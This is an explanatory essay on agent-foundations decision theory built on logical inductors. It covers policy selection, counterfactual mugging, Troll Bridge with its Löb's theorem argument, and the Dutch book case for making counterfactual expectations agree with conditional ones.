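In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can compute more than the predictor. Suppose the agent has time to compute P_n, while the predictor has time to compute only P_g(n), where g(n) is an earlier day. The predictor puts £1,000,000 in the blue box if P_g(n) gives at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box.

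An agent that acts on P_n has more computing power than the predictor and can reproduce its whole calculation, so it knows what is in the blue box. Taking both boxes is worth £1,000 more whether that box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't follow this reasoning in detail, but it learns from earlier rounds that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the blue one empty and the agent gets £1,000.

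The two-stage agent does much better if f(n) is small enough relative to g(n), because the predictor can then work out which policy the agent selected on day f(n). The early market learns that the predictor fills the box for agents with a one-boxing policy, so it selects one. With a cut-off of 95%, the best policy takes one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, earning about £1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the best policy is always to take one box.

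If the predictor were so weak that g(n) came before f(n), the early market's prices would already reflect what was in the box, and the agent would take both boxes. So the agent has to choose its policy at a stage that the predictor can reproduce.

Agents that act on proofs have no equivalent method. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that fills the box if it finds a proof, within a limited time, that the agent takes one box. The predictor uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that they are consistent, while the agent uses only the axioms but has much more time. The agent would succeed if it always stopped its own search very early, because it could prove that taking one box has a short proof, which the predictor will find, and it would not find a proof of anything better. It wouldn't need to know whether the predictor's extra assumption is true.

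But an agent that always stops early does badly on problems that need more thought. It would have to recognise that it should stop early on this one, by proving that the predictor will foresee its choice if it stops now and that waiting can't bring it the money from both boxes. The first claim requires the agent to be at an early stage, but to prove the second it must be at a stage late enough to check that the predictor's longer search in a stronger system won't reach a false conclusion. According to the comment, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that any stage meets both conditions. Roughly, a system can't use short proofs to certify that much longer ones are reliable. But an inductor can learn to trust the predictor from its record, without proving that it is reliable, and may well do so early enough to choose a policy that the predictor will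 foresee.

### A bet on a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging is the standard test of updateless choice. Soto describes a version in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, provided the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, but after the coin lands heads, paying only loses $100.

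The predictor could use the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin, with an even digit counting as heads and an odd one as tails. If the market on day f(n) cannot yet compute the digit and assigns 50% to each possibility, it values the paying policy at $450 and selects it. Even if the inductor has computed by day n that the digit is even, the policy still pays. Paying has a positive expected value as long as the early market's probability of an odd digit is above 1 in 11, so the market can favor an even digit and still select the paying policy.

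If the predictor used the third digit of pi instead, the market's prices on day f(n) might already reflect that digit, and the agent would refuse to pay. A slower-growing f would delay this, but the policy would then be chosen using a market that has had less time to learn. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that accepts bets on easier digits has to take stranger possibilities seriously. He complains that his own procedure gives no guidance on choosing f.

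An agent that chooses its policy early can still refuse some demands for money. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: a disaster is about to happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the agent $1,000,000. An agent that has received the letter and conditions on its own action will pay, because given the letter, paying shows that there is no disaster. But an agent with this policy gets the letter 99% of the time and has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for one that refuses. An agent that uses the early market to choose its policy compares these expected losses and therefore refuses.

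### Universal inductors as a prior

Before the two-stage procedure, researchers tried to build an inductor with something more like a prior. *Universal Inductors* defines a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. When each bit stands for the truth of a different basic sentence, the distributions must form a logical inductor over an empty deductive process, which outputs nothing. Conditioning a universal inductor on the theorems of arithmetic turns it into an inductor for arithmetic, as with an ordinary inductor over an empty theory.

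A universal inductor is a proper probability distribution on every day, so its conditional probabilities are better behaved than ordinary prices. It also keeps the theorems separate from the beliefs, so an agent could try to be updateless about logic by conditioning on some theorems and leaving out the one about the disputed digit. Garrabrant later concluded that universal inductors don't work for this purpose.

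*Doubts about Updatelessness* shows one reason why. Suppose the agent uses the limit of a universal inductor's probabilities and knows a long run of binary digits of a mathematical constant. The predictor bets on a much later digit, paying 2 dollars if it is 1 and asking for 1 dollar if it is 0. The limiting distribution gives some probability to every computable sequence, so after enough digits the agent is nearly certain of the later one, although nobody has shown it a theorem about that digit. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth about 2 dollars, and the agent adopts it, nearly certain that it will never have to pay. If the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −1 dollar, and the agent refuses.

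The agent does well in both cases, but it isn't updateless about the digit, because its supposed prior already contains the answer. The predictor also has trouble working out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Some traders compute the digit with standard algorithms, others with obscure or encrypted ones, and others by random sampling. To mislead them all consistently, the predictor would have to change facts connected to the digit, then facts connected to those, until it had changed all of mathematics.

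Suppose the predictor changes only the computations it can recognise, and the true digit is 1. In the simulation, an inductor whose wealthiest traders use obscure methods will still believe that the digit is 1. It will therefore adopt the policy of paying and get the reward. An inductor whose traders use standard methods will believe that the digit is 0, refuse to pay and get nothing. The reward depends on how the agent calculates as well as on what it would do, and the post concludes that the problem is unfair.

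The post instead proposes learning everything that the predictor holds fixed in its simulation before choosing a policy. Suppose a fair coin toss gives a clue that matches the digit 75% of the time. If the agent always pays, it averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars. If it looks at the clue and adopts the paying policy only when the clue is 1, it averages 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625 dollars. This assumes the predictor keeps the clue the same when it imagines the other digit. If the predictor changes the clue too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

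This rule gives the clearest answer to how early the agent should choose, though the post proves it only for ordinary probabilities, not for inductors. The rule replaces a question about mathematically impossible worlds with one about the predictor's program. But the agent then has to know which predictors it will meet and how they work, and finding this out may take a lot of computation.

### How early the choice should be

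Demski calls his procedure a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone has chosen f well. The early market's probabilities must already be sensible but not yet reflect the facts that the agent should be updateless about. His results hold for sufficiently large n, and f makes the required n much larger. If the market needed 1,000 days to reach sensible probabilities and f were the base-2 logarithm, the agent couldn't rely on the chosen policies until about day 10^301.

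*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski's follow-up, adds that an early market could in principle avoid committing too soon by selecting a policy of thinking for longer first. This would require at least a good assessment of how poor its estimates are, and the theory of logical inductors doesn't guarantee even that on any particular day. Thinking for longer is also a kind of updating, which updateless choice was supposed to avoid.

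Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding about each one immediately. Demski answered that the first price tables would be too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. In a later comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage, so that the prices on day f(f(n)) would determine how to use the market on day f(n). With the logarithm above and n = 1,048,576, the prices of day 4 would determine how to use those of day 20. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried something similar and that it didn't remove the trade-off. Extra stages give the agent more chances to avoid acting on harmful information, but they also make it rely on an even less informed market. In his view, no choice of f can be right in general, because early prices are unreliable when the market hasn't yet learned enough, and we can only look for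 a choice that works in the situations we expect.

The number of possible policies is another difficulty. In principle, a policy can depend on every price in the later market. Even if it depended only on whether each of 20 prices was above 50 cents, there would be 2^20 possible patterns, and so 2^1,048,576 policies for choosing between two actions. *Predictable Exploration* suggests basing policies on a few important prices, as NicerBot does, but does not say how to choose them. Demski's later version lets a policy be any program on the growing list, and he notes that most of the interesting ones seem to need little running time of their own, since they rely on the later market for most of the computation. The policy is still fixed once the early market selects it. It may be able to copy better policies that it finds later, but Demski has no proof that it would do this sensibly, and he would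 prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use.

### Trying to commit before the other player

If others can foresee the agent's policy, they can also influence which policy it chooses. NicerBot does well against opponents who simply choose their best response to it. A shrewder opponent could defect whenever it foresees NicerBot, and cooperate 60% of the time when it foresees that the agent will always cooperate. With the earlier payoffs, the agent gets about 1 from NicerBot and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from always cooperating, so it learns to always cooperate. The opponent then gets 2.4, more than the 2 it would get if both always cooperated. *Predictable Exploration* acknowledges this weakness and suggests that further stages of policy choice might help.

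A different problem arises when two agents both choose early in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves, 0 if both do and −10 if they crash. If she is more than 90% confident that the other will swerve, her best policy is to drive straight. Committing to this early also gives her an advantage, because an opponent who thinks for longer and discovers the commitment will swerve. But if both drivers commit based on equally optimistic early prices, they crash.

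*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes this as a race to make the least informed decision. Each agent wants to choose its policy before the other does but also to understand how the other will respond, so it has to solve a harder problem in less time. Demski argues that agents normally reach a workable arrangement by learning from experience with each other, or from imagined rounds of the same game, which an agent cannot do if it commits before learning. He suggests that agents might instead learn when to be updateless, but leaves open whether that would improve cooperation.

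Soto draws a similar conclusion from his work with Demski, in which they tried to build updateless choice on logical inductors. Their framework left open which information the agent should update on, which Soto calls a "free parameter". Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, since it can learn a fact and still respond to it as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide, with the beliefs it has at the time, which facts may affect later actions, and two agents with different early beliefs may make incompatible commitments.

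Another commenter proposed updating on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not rush to commit before thinking. It would lose money in the bet on a digit of pi, but the commenter expected such bets to be rare. Demski had leaned the same way in 2019, although he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between them and thought bargaining could often produce situations equivalent to the bet.

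For an inductor-based agent, the proposal would solve Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem if the random bits counted as observations. It would not help in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent computes the forecast itself and would go back to taking both boxes. The designer would also have to mark which facts are observations, because a logical inductor makes no distinction among the outputs of its deductive process.

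## Conditional or counterfactual expectations: Troll Bridge and the Dutch book

The two-stage procedure changes the day on which the agent consults the market, but the agent still values a policy by conditioning on it. The exploring agent values its actions in the same way. Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which this method fails even though the agent obeys the chicken rule. The post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

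An agent wants to get to the far side of a stream. It can wade, which has utility 0, or use a bridge, which has utility 10 if the bridge holds. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". What counts as a dumb reason depends on how the agent works. Suppose that it has a probability P for every sentence, and that it goes through these lines in order and stops at the first that applies:

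1. If P("the agent crosses") = 0, cross.
2. If P("the agent stays off the bridge") = 0, stay off.
3. Otherwise, compare the conditional expected utilities, and cross only if crossing has the higher one.

Lines 1 and 2 are a chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of line 1. Suppose also that the agent assigns probability 0 to exactly the sentences that arithmetic refutes. Line 1 would then apply only if arithmetic had proved that the agent won't cross. Since the agent would cross anyway, arithmetic would have proved something false. Hardly anyone expects this, but the agent can't rule it out, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

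The agent becomes certain that crossing would bring −10, although it seems more reasonable to weigh the risk. If the agent put the chance of such a breakdown at 1%, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than wading.

### Löb's theorem and the refusal to cross

The argument depends on Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Write □P for "arithmetic proves P". The theorem states that

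if arithmetic proves □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.

Arithmetic proves □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves, even though □P → P means only that P is true if arithmetic proves it. Suppose that arithmetic proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves that arithmetic does not prove P. "P is false" could contradict the other axioms only if they proved P, so the enlarged theory in effect proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent. So "P is false" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, which means that arithmetic proves P.

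Now let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's probabilities respect proofs, so X has probability 1. Unless crossing has probability 0, its conditional expected utility is therefore −10.
4. Staying off the bridge is worth 0, so the agent did not cross because of line 3. It must have crossed because of line 1.
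5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if arithmetic proves X, then X is true. This reasoning uses only the programs of the agent and the troll, so arithmetic can carry it out, and it proves □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves X.
8. The agent gives X probability 1, values crossing at −10 and stays off the bridge.

The proof doesn't use the agent's prior opinion about a breakdown, so the agent refuses to cross whatever that opinion was. It would still refuse if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. X is true, but only because the agent never crosses. If the agent had crossed because of line 3, the troll would have left the bridge alone and the agent would have got 10.

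Removing the chicken rule doesn't help, because it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge* describes this as a catch-22, since the rule that blocks those proofs makes a new kind of bad proof possible. Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help either. If the agent crossed whenever the two options were equal, a troll that also punished crossing on a tie would lead to the same result.

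The original version has no probabilities. The troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent, and the agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. This agent also refuses to cross, but its refusal is easier to defend, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Its reasoning is still odd, because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when one would expect it to be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

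### Exploration and experience

In *Troll Bridge*, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random to explore, because exploring is not a judgement that crossing is a good idea. Exploration therefore doesn't teach the agent that the bridge is safe. The proof changes only slightly. If arithmetic proves that crossing on a certain day brings −10, and the agent crosses on that day, it must be exploring or following line 1. The troll blows up the bridge in either case, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

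The post also considers an exploring agent that takes its estimates from a logical inductor and faces a long series of bridges. The agent may cross many times, getting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops. After that it crosses only when it explores, and the troll punishes those crossings, so its later experience supports the refusal. The post states this result without proof, since the proof is more complicated than the one for ordinary probabilities.

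A troll can also discourage an agent that learns from rewards alone and does no logical reasoning. If such an agent initially expects crossing to go badly, it crosses only to explore, gets blown up each time and never becomes more optimistic. If it initially expects crossing to go well, it keeps crossing safely forever. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) uses this contrast to set two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could just cross and be fine. A troll that punished everyone without a record of safe crossings would pass the first test but fail the second, since nobody could ever build such a record.

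### Whether the agent reasons badly

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning looked sane when put differently. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It must then have proved that its logic is consistent, which is possible only if the logic is inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up.

A reply compared this to a chess player judging a move. Suppose she sees that she can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. It would be absurd to reject the sacrifice because only bad players give up their queens and a bad player would bungle the next few moves. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is foolish. Otherwise she might avoid a move only because it looks foolish, even though it looks foolish only because she avoids it.

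I think the commenter's defence is fair for the purely proof-based agent, but it does not apply to the agent that uses probabilities. That agent can take a calculated risk, so it could cross without first proving that its logic is consistent. It has no independent reason to think that only a breakdown would make it cross.

An onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge can rightly infer that something has gone wrong and expect an explosion. But the agent uses the same inference to decide whether to step onto the bridge, like the person who gives up harmless smoking because it would be evidence of a bad gene. The tickle defence worked for the smoker because she could feel her craving, but the agent can't learn by introspection whether arithmetic is consistent.

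### Which step to give up

Limiting an agent's proof search may only delay its refusal to cross. Step 7 is an obvious step to question, because Löb's theorem is about everything that arithmetic could ever prove, while a real agent searches a limited number of proofs. But the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, and there are also versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

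*Passing Troll Bridge* gives up step 3, in which a proof of X makes the agent believe X. With an ordinary inductor, once X is proved, any trader can buy shares in X for less than a dollar without risk. A trader that buys enough of them will overwhelm a rich "enforcing" trader that has been keeping the agent on course to cross. The post changes the traders' budgets to limit how many bets a trader can make. A proof of X then doesn't promptly cancel the enforcing trader's power, so the agent can't show that such a proof would stop it from crossing. The enforcing trader is helpful here because it keeps the agent crossing a bridge that is safe.

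Demski finds this escape interesting but unprincipled. An inductor that responds slowly to proofs lets other traders profit, and by every standard for good beliefs it should respond faster. Yet responding faster makes the agent's decisions worse, and nothing in the theory of belief explains why the inductor should respond slowly in this one case.

Another response is to accept X as true but deny that it describes what would happen if the agent crossed. Eisenstat argued for this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, using an earlier example without a troll. Action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof that action 1 yields 10.

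Arithmetic proves that action 1 brings 0. Suppose that the agent took action 1 and got something else. Then arithmetic must be consistent, and the agent must have found the proof it was searching for. This search can be verified in arithmetic, so arithmetic would also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The supposition is therefore consistent with arithmetic. This means that arithmetic plus the supposition proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and arithmetic disproves the supposition.

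Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that if arithmetic proves that an action has some consequence, and proves the opposite only at much greater length or not at all, then the action would really have that consequence. On this view, action 1 would bring 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent, though most people would expect action 1 to bring 10. Preferring short proofs doesn't avoid the problem. If the agent searches proofs of up to n symbols, the length of the misleading proof that action 1 brings 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that it brings 10 must be longer than n.

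Eisenstat thought the misleading proof went wrong by reasoning backwards, from the agent's action to the success of the agent's search, even though the search causes the action. Step 4 of the Troll Bridge proof reasons backwards in the same way, from the crossing to the conclusion that line 1 applied. Pearl's method of cutting the arrows into an action rules out such inferences in a causal diagram, but Eisenstat pointed out that nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

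Soares and Fallenstein had tried to draw such a diagram for two identical programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. It has a single point for the program's output, with arrows to both players' moves, so changing that output changes both moves. But whoever draws it has to recognise that the players run the same program, even if one copy is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Other programs may depend on the agent's output without containing a copy of its code. An opponent might match the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, or might rely on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for how a change in one program's output should affect programs like these.

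A *counterpossible* is a supposition that is logically impossible. People can sometimes reason sensibly about counterpossibles. For example, most experts think, though nobody has proved it, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If somebody proved this, we could still describe how internet encryption would fail if all such problems were easy to solve. In formal logic, though, everything follows from a falsehood, so no description is better than any other. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether logical inductors reason well about counterpossibles. Their theorem about conditional prices doesn't settle this, because it guarantees nothing useful once the condition contradicts the axioms. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

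### Contracts on what would happen

Demski writes that he gradually realised Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed such a method. The laws of probability require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, and don't determine what anyone should believe about tomorrow's weather. A theory of counterfactuals could similarly allow almost any opinion and rule out only inconsistent combinations.

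Demski calls the minimal version permissive causal decision theory. He uses "causal" for any theory that values actions by counterfactual expectations, whether or not it involves physical causes. The theory adds statements of the form "if B were true, A would be true" to the language as a new basic kind, and imposes one main rule: if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A must be true. Further rules are possible, as long as they still allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

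In a logical inductor, traders could buy and sell contracts on these statements. If the agent takes an action, the contract on the utility that action would bring pays the actual utility. If the agent takes a different action, the contract stays open, whereas a conditional contract would be refunded. The agent takes the action a with the highest counterfactual expectation, which I will write as C(U | a). It has no chicken rule and no forced exploration.

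This agent can cross the bridge, because step 4 no longer works. Even if arithmetic proved X, C(U | cross) could still be 10, and the agent would then cross because crossing looked good. The troll would leave the bridge alone, and X would be false. So the old argument no longer proves □X → X in arithmetic, and without that, Löb's theorem can't be used to derive X.

An agent without forced exploration can still experiment when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, as AIXI does. Demski prefers this approach because forced exploration eventually leads to disaster, but it gives a weaker guarantee of learning. He expects any proof that such an agent learns well to need several assumptions, including that the agent believes there are no traps, that it gets good feedback on its utility, and that it doesn't face problems like Newcomb's.

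### Two hypotheses about Newcomb's boxes

Demski uses an example to show why Newcomb's problem causes trouble. The small box holds 1 dollar. The big box holds 10 dollars if a perfect predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the price, on the day of the choice, of the sentence "the agent takes only the big box". Two groups of traders disagree about how much the agent would get from each choice.

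| | C(U \| one box) | C(U \| both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

Under the physical hypothesis, the choice can't change what is in the big box, so both options include the same 10p. Under the logical hypothesis, the forecast always matches the choice. Since the predictor is perfect, the logical hypothesis is right about whichever option the agent takes.

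Suppose the physical hypothesis sets the prices and the agent clearly prefers to take both boxes. The inductor will predict this, so p is near 0, and both hypotheses then imply that taking both boxes is worth about 1 dollar. The agent gets 1 dollar and neither side gains. The hypotheses still disagree about whether taking one box is worth 0 or 10, but the agent doesn't take one box, so this disagreement isn't tested.

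The days that matter are those when the agent is hard to predict, for instance because the value of experimenting offsets the dollar it would lose by taking one box. If p is one-half, the expected payoff under the physical hypothesis is 5 dollars for one box and 6 for both. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a contract on one box at 5 and sells a contract on both at 6. The trader is right about the value of whichever option the agent takes.

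| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract on one box, bought at 5 | Pays 10, a gain of 5 | Stays open; price falls to 0, a loss of 5 |
| Contract on both boxes, sold at 6 | Stays open; price rises to 11, a loss of 5 | Pays 1, a gain of 5 |

The losses come from the contracts that stay open. Once the market learns that the agent took one box, p rises to 1, and under the physical hypothesis the agent would have got 11 dollars for taking both boxes. Nothing will ever disprove this, so the price can stay at 11. With conditional contracts, the market would have refunded the bet on the untaken option, and the trader would have made 5 dollars either way. Competition would soon have moved the prices to 10 and 1.

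The same cancellation happens for any p. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains 10 − 10p on one contract and loses 10 − 10p on the other. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader gains 10p on one contract and loses 10p on the other. A trader that held only one of the contracts would be betting on which option the agent will take, and would profit only if it could predict that better than the market does.

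Demski suspected that the logical hypothesis might never profit, but he left this to be checked. The calculation above assumes that the open contracts keep following the physical hypothesis. They may not, because an inductor's budgets count an open contract at the worst value it might still have. Traders on both sides would accumulate possible losses that never go away, which limits how long either side can keep betting at full size.

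Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's belief as reasonable. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it might think that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for the money, and nothing it observes could refute this. Demski agreed that learning is impossible if the predictor really works this way, but he didn't think this justified a market in which the physical hypothesis can win forever in the ordinary problem. An agent should also be able to solve five-and-ten by trying both bills, and he worried that such a market would interfere with this.

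A similar weakness affects an earlier proposal by Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) His traders receive a possible action as an input, so the market produces a separate table of prices for each action. The agent calculates each action's expected utility from its table and takes the best action. Afterwards, the algorithm scores the traders only on the bets they made with the agent's actual action as input.

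In the five-and-ten problem, a trader could predict 0.5 when the input is 5 and 0 when the input is 10. If the agent takes 5, the trader gets a perfect score and keeps its influence over both tables. Benson-Tilsen expected this kind of problem and offered the scheme only as a natural baseline.

### The Dutch book

Demski rejected the permissive theory because of a betting argument. He gave an early version in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and later a more rigorous one. Take any action a for which the agent's counterfactual expectation, c, differs from its conditional expectation, e. Just before the agent chooses, a bookie offers it a bet that has no effect unless it takes a. If e is higher than c, the bet pays U − c; if c is higher, it pays c − U. The agent's expected gain from the bet is therefore

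P(a) × |c − e|.

The bookie charges 2d for the bet, with d small enough that the agent accepts. Then, as part of the agent's choice of action, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for d. If the agent is considering a, it now uses its counterfactual expectation, under which U is worth c and the bet is worth nothing. If it is considering another action, the bet has no effect and is again worth nothing. The agent therefore sells the bet back whichever action it takes, and loses d overall.

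In the Newcomb example with p at one-half, the physical hypothesis makes c = 5 for taking one box, while e = 10 because the predictor is perfect. The bet pays U − 5 if the agent takes one box. Beforehand, this is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.50 dollars, so the agent pays 1 dollar for it. When it is about to choose, the agent considers the bet worthless and sells it for 50 cents, losing 50 cents on the two trades. If it then takes one box, it also misses the 5 dollars the bet would have paid.

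The argument has five premises:

1. Just before choosing, the agent gives a a probability above 0.
2. It values a bet made before the choice by its ordinary conditional expectations.
3. While choosing, it values everything, including the bet, by its counterfactual expectations.
4. Offering the bets doesn't change the probabilities or payoffs of the original problem.
5. It is irrational to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

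The bookie can work without knowing what the agent will do, because it only needs c, e and P(a), all of which the agent also knows.

The first premise is the easiest to challenge. An agent that knows its own estimates could work out which action is best and give all the others probability 0. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations would then have to match only for the action it takes. A two-boxer can accept that, since she and the evidential decision theorist agree about what to expect from two-boxing. Demski concedes that the Dutch book doesn't apply to such an agent. He replies that an inductor usually doesn't know its own prices exactly, and that a theory of rational choice should also be a good guide for agents that are unsure what they will do.

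For an inductor, the total amount a bookie can win also matters. Suppose p is always 0.01. For taking one box, c is 0.10 and e is 10, so the bet is worth about 10 cents, and a bookie who makes it every day can win an unlimited amount. If p instead halved each day, starting at one-half, the bets would be worth less than 10 dollars altogether. The logical induction criterion allows a limited loss, so the two expectations could continue to differ for very rare actions.

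Forced exploration would keep the probability of every action above zero, but it creates another problem. Suppose a woman never wants to press a certain button, but buys insurance in case her hand slips and presses it anyway. After she decides not to press the button, her hand may still slip, so the insurance is still valuable and she has no reason to sell it cheaply. The bookie's argument works only if she treats "press the button" as something she is choosing, when it would be an accident. Demski answers that the theory still gives bad advice about each possible action, even if the agent's program stops it from acting on that advice. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, which works best when the agent is unsure what it will choose, and much less well when it is unsure only whether it will do what it has chosen.

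Others have objected that between the two offers, the agent learns which action it is taking. Demski replies that considering an action isn't the same as learning that one will take it. Even if the agent did learn this, it could have foreseen that it would sell the bet back whatever it learned, so it shouldn't have bought the bet. But if its estimates might change for some other reason before it chooses, the bet might not seem worthless at that point, and the bookie no longer has a guaranteed profit.

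Another concern is that buying a bet on one's own action gives one a reason to take that action. Demski proposes making the bets tiny, perhaps a thousandth of their original size, so that they affect the choice only if two actions are almost exactly tied. He admits that this isn't completely convincing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), published in a philosophy journal, reaches a related conclusion. It describes a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money on average, then extends it to a series of choices in which the loss is certain. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski was unsure how much weight such arguments deserve. Because both causal and evidential agents sometimes want to restrict their own later choices, he asked why vulnerability to a Dutch book should count as a special failing.

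The conclusion requires the two kinds of expectation to agree, but it doesn't require the agent to take one box. When the predictor was the agent's own inductor, the conditional expectation of taking 10 was 0.005 higher than that of taking 5. A logical hypothesis that credited taking 5 with the whole large reward would disagree with those conditional expectations, so the bookie could take money from an agent that believed it.

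### Agreement without definition

Demski therefore had one argument, the Dutch book, for making counterfactual expectations equal to conditional ones, and another, Troll Bridge, against calculating them as conditional expectations. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation the agent actually faces, but not by definition. By then Eisenstat had accepted the Dutch book argument and held much the same view.

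An agent might value crossing the bridge at 10 and wading at 0 by both conditional and counterfactual expectations, which leaves a bookie no difference to exploit. If arithmetic proved X, as assumed in the Troll Bridge proof, the conditional expectation of crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, and the bridge would hold. The proof therefore fails at step 4, and arithmetic doesn't prove X by this route. The conditional expectation never has to fall, so the two expectations would differ only in a situation that never arises.

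A troll could try to exploit even this by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would no longer be a fair problem, because the troll would be punishing every agent that didn't decide by conditional expectations. Agents that do decide that way don't cross, so no agent could cross safely. He has also conceded that his approach only makes crossing permissible. With a bad enough distribution of wealth among the traders, an agent could still conclude that it shouldn't cross, and he would need a further principle to call that irrational.

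Demski wants what he calls a restrictive theory, which would add enough rules to the permissive theory that counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones over time, at least where there is good feedback. But the rules must not force the agent to lower its opinion of an action as soon as arithmetic proves that the action leads to something bad. Demski hadn't found such rules when he wrote the post, but he described two ways to look for them.

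One option is to add axioms that would let the logical hypothesis win in Newcomb's problem while leaving the agent free to cross the bridge. The other option is to change the contracts. With ordinary conditional contracts, in a market that respects proofs exactly, a proof of "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10" forces the probability of −10 conditional on crossing to be 1. Eisenstat's repair for the five-and-ten problem relied on the same effect. Demski wants a new basic contract that is refunded if the agent doesn't cross, but whose price the proof doesn't automatically determine. If crossing never turned out badly in practice, traders could keep pricing it as safe.

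This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, even where it is defined. Some philosophers already deny that the formula defines conditional probability, because it gives no answer when the condition has probability 0, but as far as Demski knew, they still accept its answer in other cases. He thought somebody might once have worked out a suitable contract for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He suspected the contract had responded to such proofs anyway.

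Refunds would also make the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem safe again, because the market would refund every bet on an action the agent doesn't take. Demski expects the agent would most likely need the chicken rule after all. He thinks this would be acceptable in Troll Bridge, since the agent could have crossed because of the new contracts' prices, and step 4 could no longer conclude that line 1 was responsible. But the agent would still have to take each action often enough for the refunds to stop protecting bad traders, and this exploration has its own drawbacks.

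He suggests human feedback as another source of evidence. An agent on its own never learns what an untaken action would have led to, but a human supervisor could comment on the estimates that look most wrong, which might settle some of the contracts that would otherwise stay open. The feedback would be sparse and rough, because people couldn't review every option in every decision and often find it hard to put a number on how good an outcome is.

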